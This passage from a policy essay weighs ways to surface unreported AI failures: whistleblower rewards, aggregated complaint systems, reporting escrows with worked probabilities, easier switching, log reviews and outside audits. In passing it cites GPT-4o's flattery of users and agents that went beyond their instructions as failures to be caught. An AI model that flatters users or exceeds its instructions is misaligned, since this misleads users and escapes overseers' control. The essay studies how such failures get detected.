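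Rewards have several drawbacks. They attract weak claims, which staff must sort through, and the SEC's report for 2025 highlighted frivolous applications. They can also draw reports away from the people who could fix a problem fastest. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) points out that the Justice Department pays only for information it doesn't already have, so employees have a reason to contact it before telling their company. And when the reward is a share of the penalty, someone may gain by waiting for the wrongdoing to grow before reporting it.

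Whistleblower award schemes can also lose support. SEC awards to whistleblowers fell to $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, far below previous years. An employee deciding whether to risk their career has to guess how generous the agency will be when the case ends several years later.

A share of penalties would also offer little to most people who report AI failures, because many failures break no law and so lead to no penalty. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If California paid 10% to 30% of that, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000, far less than the roughly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Fixed payments for useful reports would not depend on penalties, but someone would have to fund them and decide which reports qualified.

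### Combining many people's reports

Three hundred similar complaints about a chatbot are harder to dismiss as bad luck or badly worded questions than one is. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes collecting complaints about a particular AI system, looking for patterns over time, and deciding in advance which patterns will lead to action. This could raise p, because each report adds to the evidence even if it proves little alone. Publishing the patterns could also help people who, like the British postmasters, think nobody else has their problem.

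Who runs the reporting system affects how much it helps dependent people. In one of the proposal's examples, a hospital collects staff reports about an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. The hospital might find that the tool makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, then warn its clinicians and tell the vendor without naming the clinicians who had complained. But the hospital would know who they were, so a clinician who feared the hospital would need an outside body to collect the reports.

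Public systems of this kind are not yet widely used for AI. People report some problems on social media instead, and users' posts helped alert OpenAI to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. But the flattery affected many people and made for funny screenshots. Posts about a fault that affects a few patients or job applicants are less likely to spread.

A *reporting escrow* goes further by keeping each report sealed until another person reports the same thing. This lowers r because nobody has to complain alone, and raises p because the reports support one another. But a report with no match never reaches anyone.

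Suppose each witness to a fault has a 10% chance of reporting it openly, and a 30% chance of reporting it to an escrow that withholds reports until two match. If ten people saw the fault, the escrow raises the chance that the deployer hears about it from 65% to 85%. If only three saw it, the escrow lowers the chance from 27% to 22%. An escrow is therefore most useful for faults that many people see. It is a poor choice for urgent faults because the first report has to wait for a second.

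Boudreau and colleagues warn that escrows could miss most harassment. Among teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment under hard garbling, only 8% had a second worker who did. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. But these estimates come from about seven respondents per team, and teams averaged about 53 eligible workers. An escrow open to everyone would probably find more matches, unless the victims had different harassers.

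Reports of AI failures would also be hard to match, because two people rarely get exactly the same answer from a chatbot. Someone has to decide whether two reports describe the same fault. If the matching rules are too strict, reports of a real pattern stay sealed, but if they are too loose, the escrow may release a report that nobody else supports and expose the person who filed it.

### Making it easier to leave

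If dependence discourages reporting, reducing dependence should help even when the chance of retaliation stays the same. The accounting software company in an earlier example faced a 10% chance of losing an AI contract worth 200 units, and would warn the public only if a fix was worth more than 180. If standard formats and portable data made switching cheaper, so that losing the contract cost the company only 50, the threshold would fall to 105. Even if switching were free, the threshold would fall only to 80, because the company would still lose sales by admitting the fault.

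Governments have other reasons to make switching easier, such as encouraging competition. From January 2027, for example, the EU's Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch. Any effect on reporting would be a side benefit, and nobody appears to have measured it.

Employees would lose less money by leaving if they could keep and sell their vested shares, and more time to find a new sponsor would help those on work visas. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for people who help with certain investigations.

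Easier exit could also reduce complaints, as Hirschman's theory predicts, because clients can leave instead of complaining. Deployers could still learn about some of the problems by asking departing clients, who no longer have a contract to protect, what went wrong.

### Finding failures without a willing reporter

Audits and log reviews can find problems that nobody reports. In hospitals, reviewers who read patients' records found harm that staff had never reported. An AI deployer can similarly search its logs for dangerous answers, failed tasks or agents that went beyond their instructions, even when users or staff are afraid to report them.

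Anthropic's Clio system sorts a large batch of conversations into groups and uses Claude to label them. This can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, and it includes people who would never press a feedback button. But *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* points out that Clio and reports capture different things. If a chatbot gives a patient a plausible but wrong answer about a medicine, the conversation may look like a success. Only the patient or a doctor may later learn that the advice was harmful.

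Logs are also less useful for finding misuse by powerful customers. Microsoft did not look at what the Israeli military had stored on its cloud because it considered the content private. Ordinary users would also object on privacy grounds if a deployer read everyone's conversations to find a few failures. And if the deployer is misusing a system, the people who review the logs may work for the managers responsible.

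With log reviews, therefore, the deployer, rather than the person who saw the failure, decides whether to disclose it. The deployer may then keep quiet, as hospitals did about most of the cases they should have reported to outside bodies. For example, a company could find 400 failures in its logs and publish only 20.

Outside auditors can reduce underreporting if they choose which records to examine and can publish what they find. They still depend on the deployer for complete records, and employees may be the only people who know that something is missing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends combining whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harm. An employee who can safely tell an auditor where to look doesn't have to prove the failure alone, and the auditor can look beyond what the company chooses to show.
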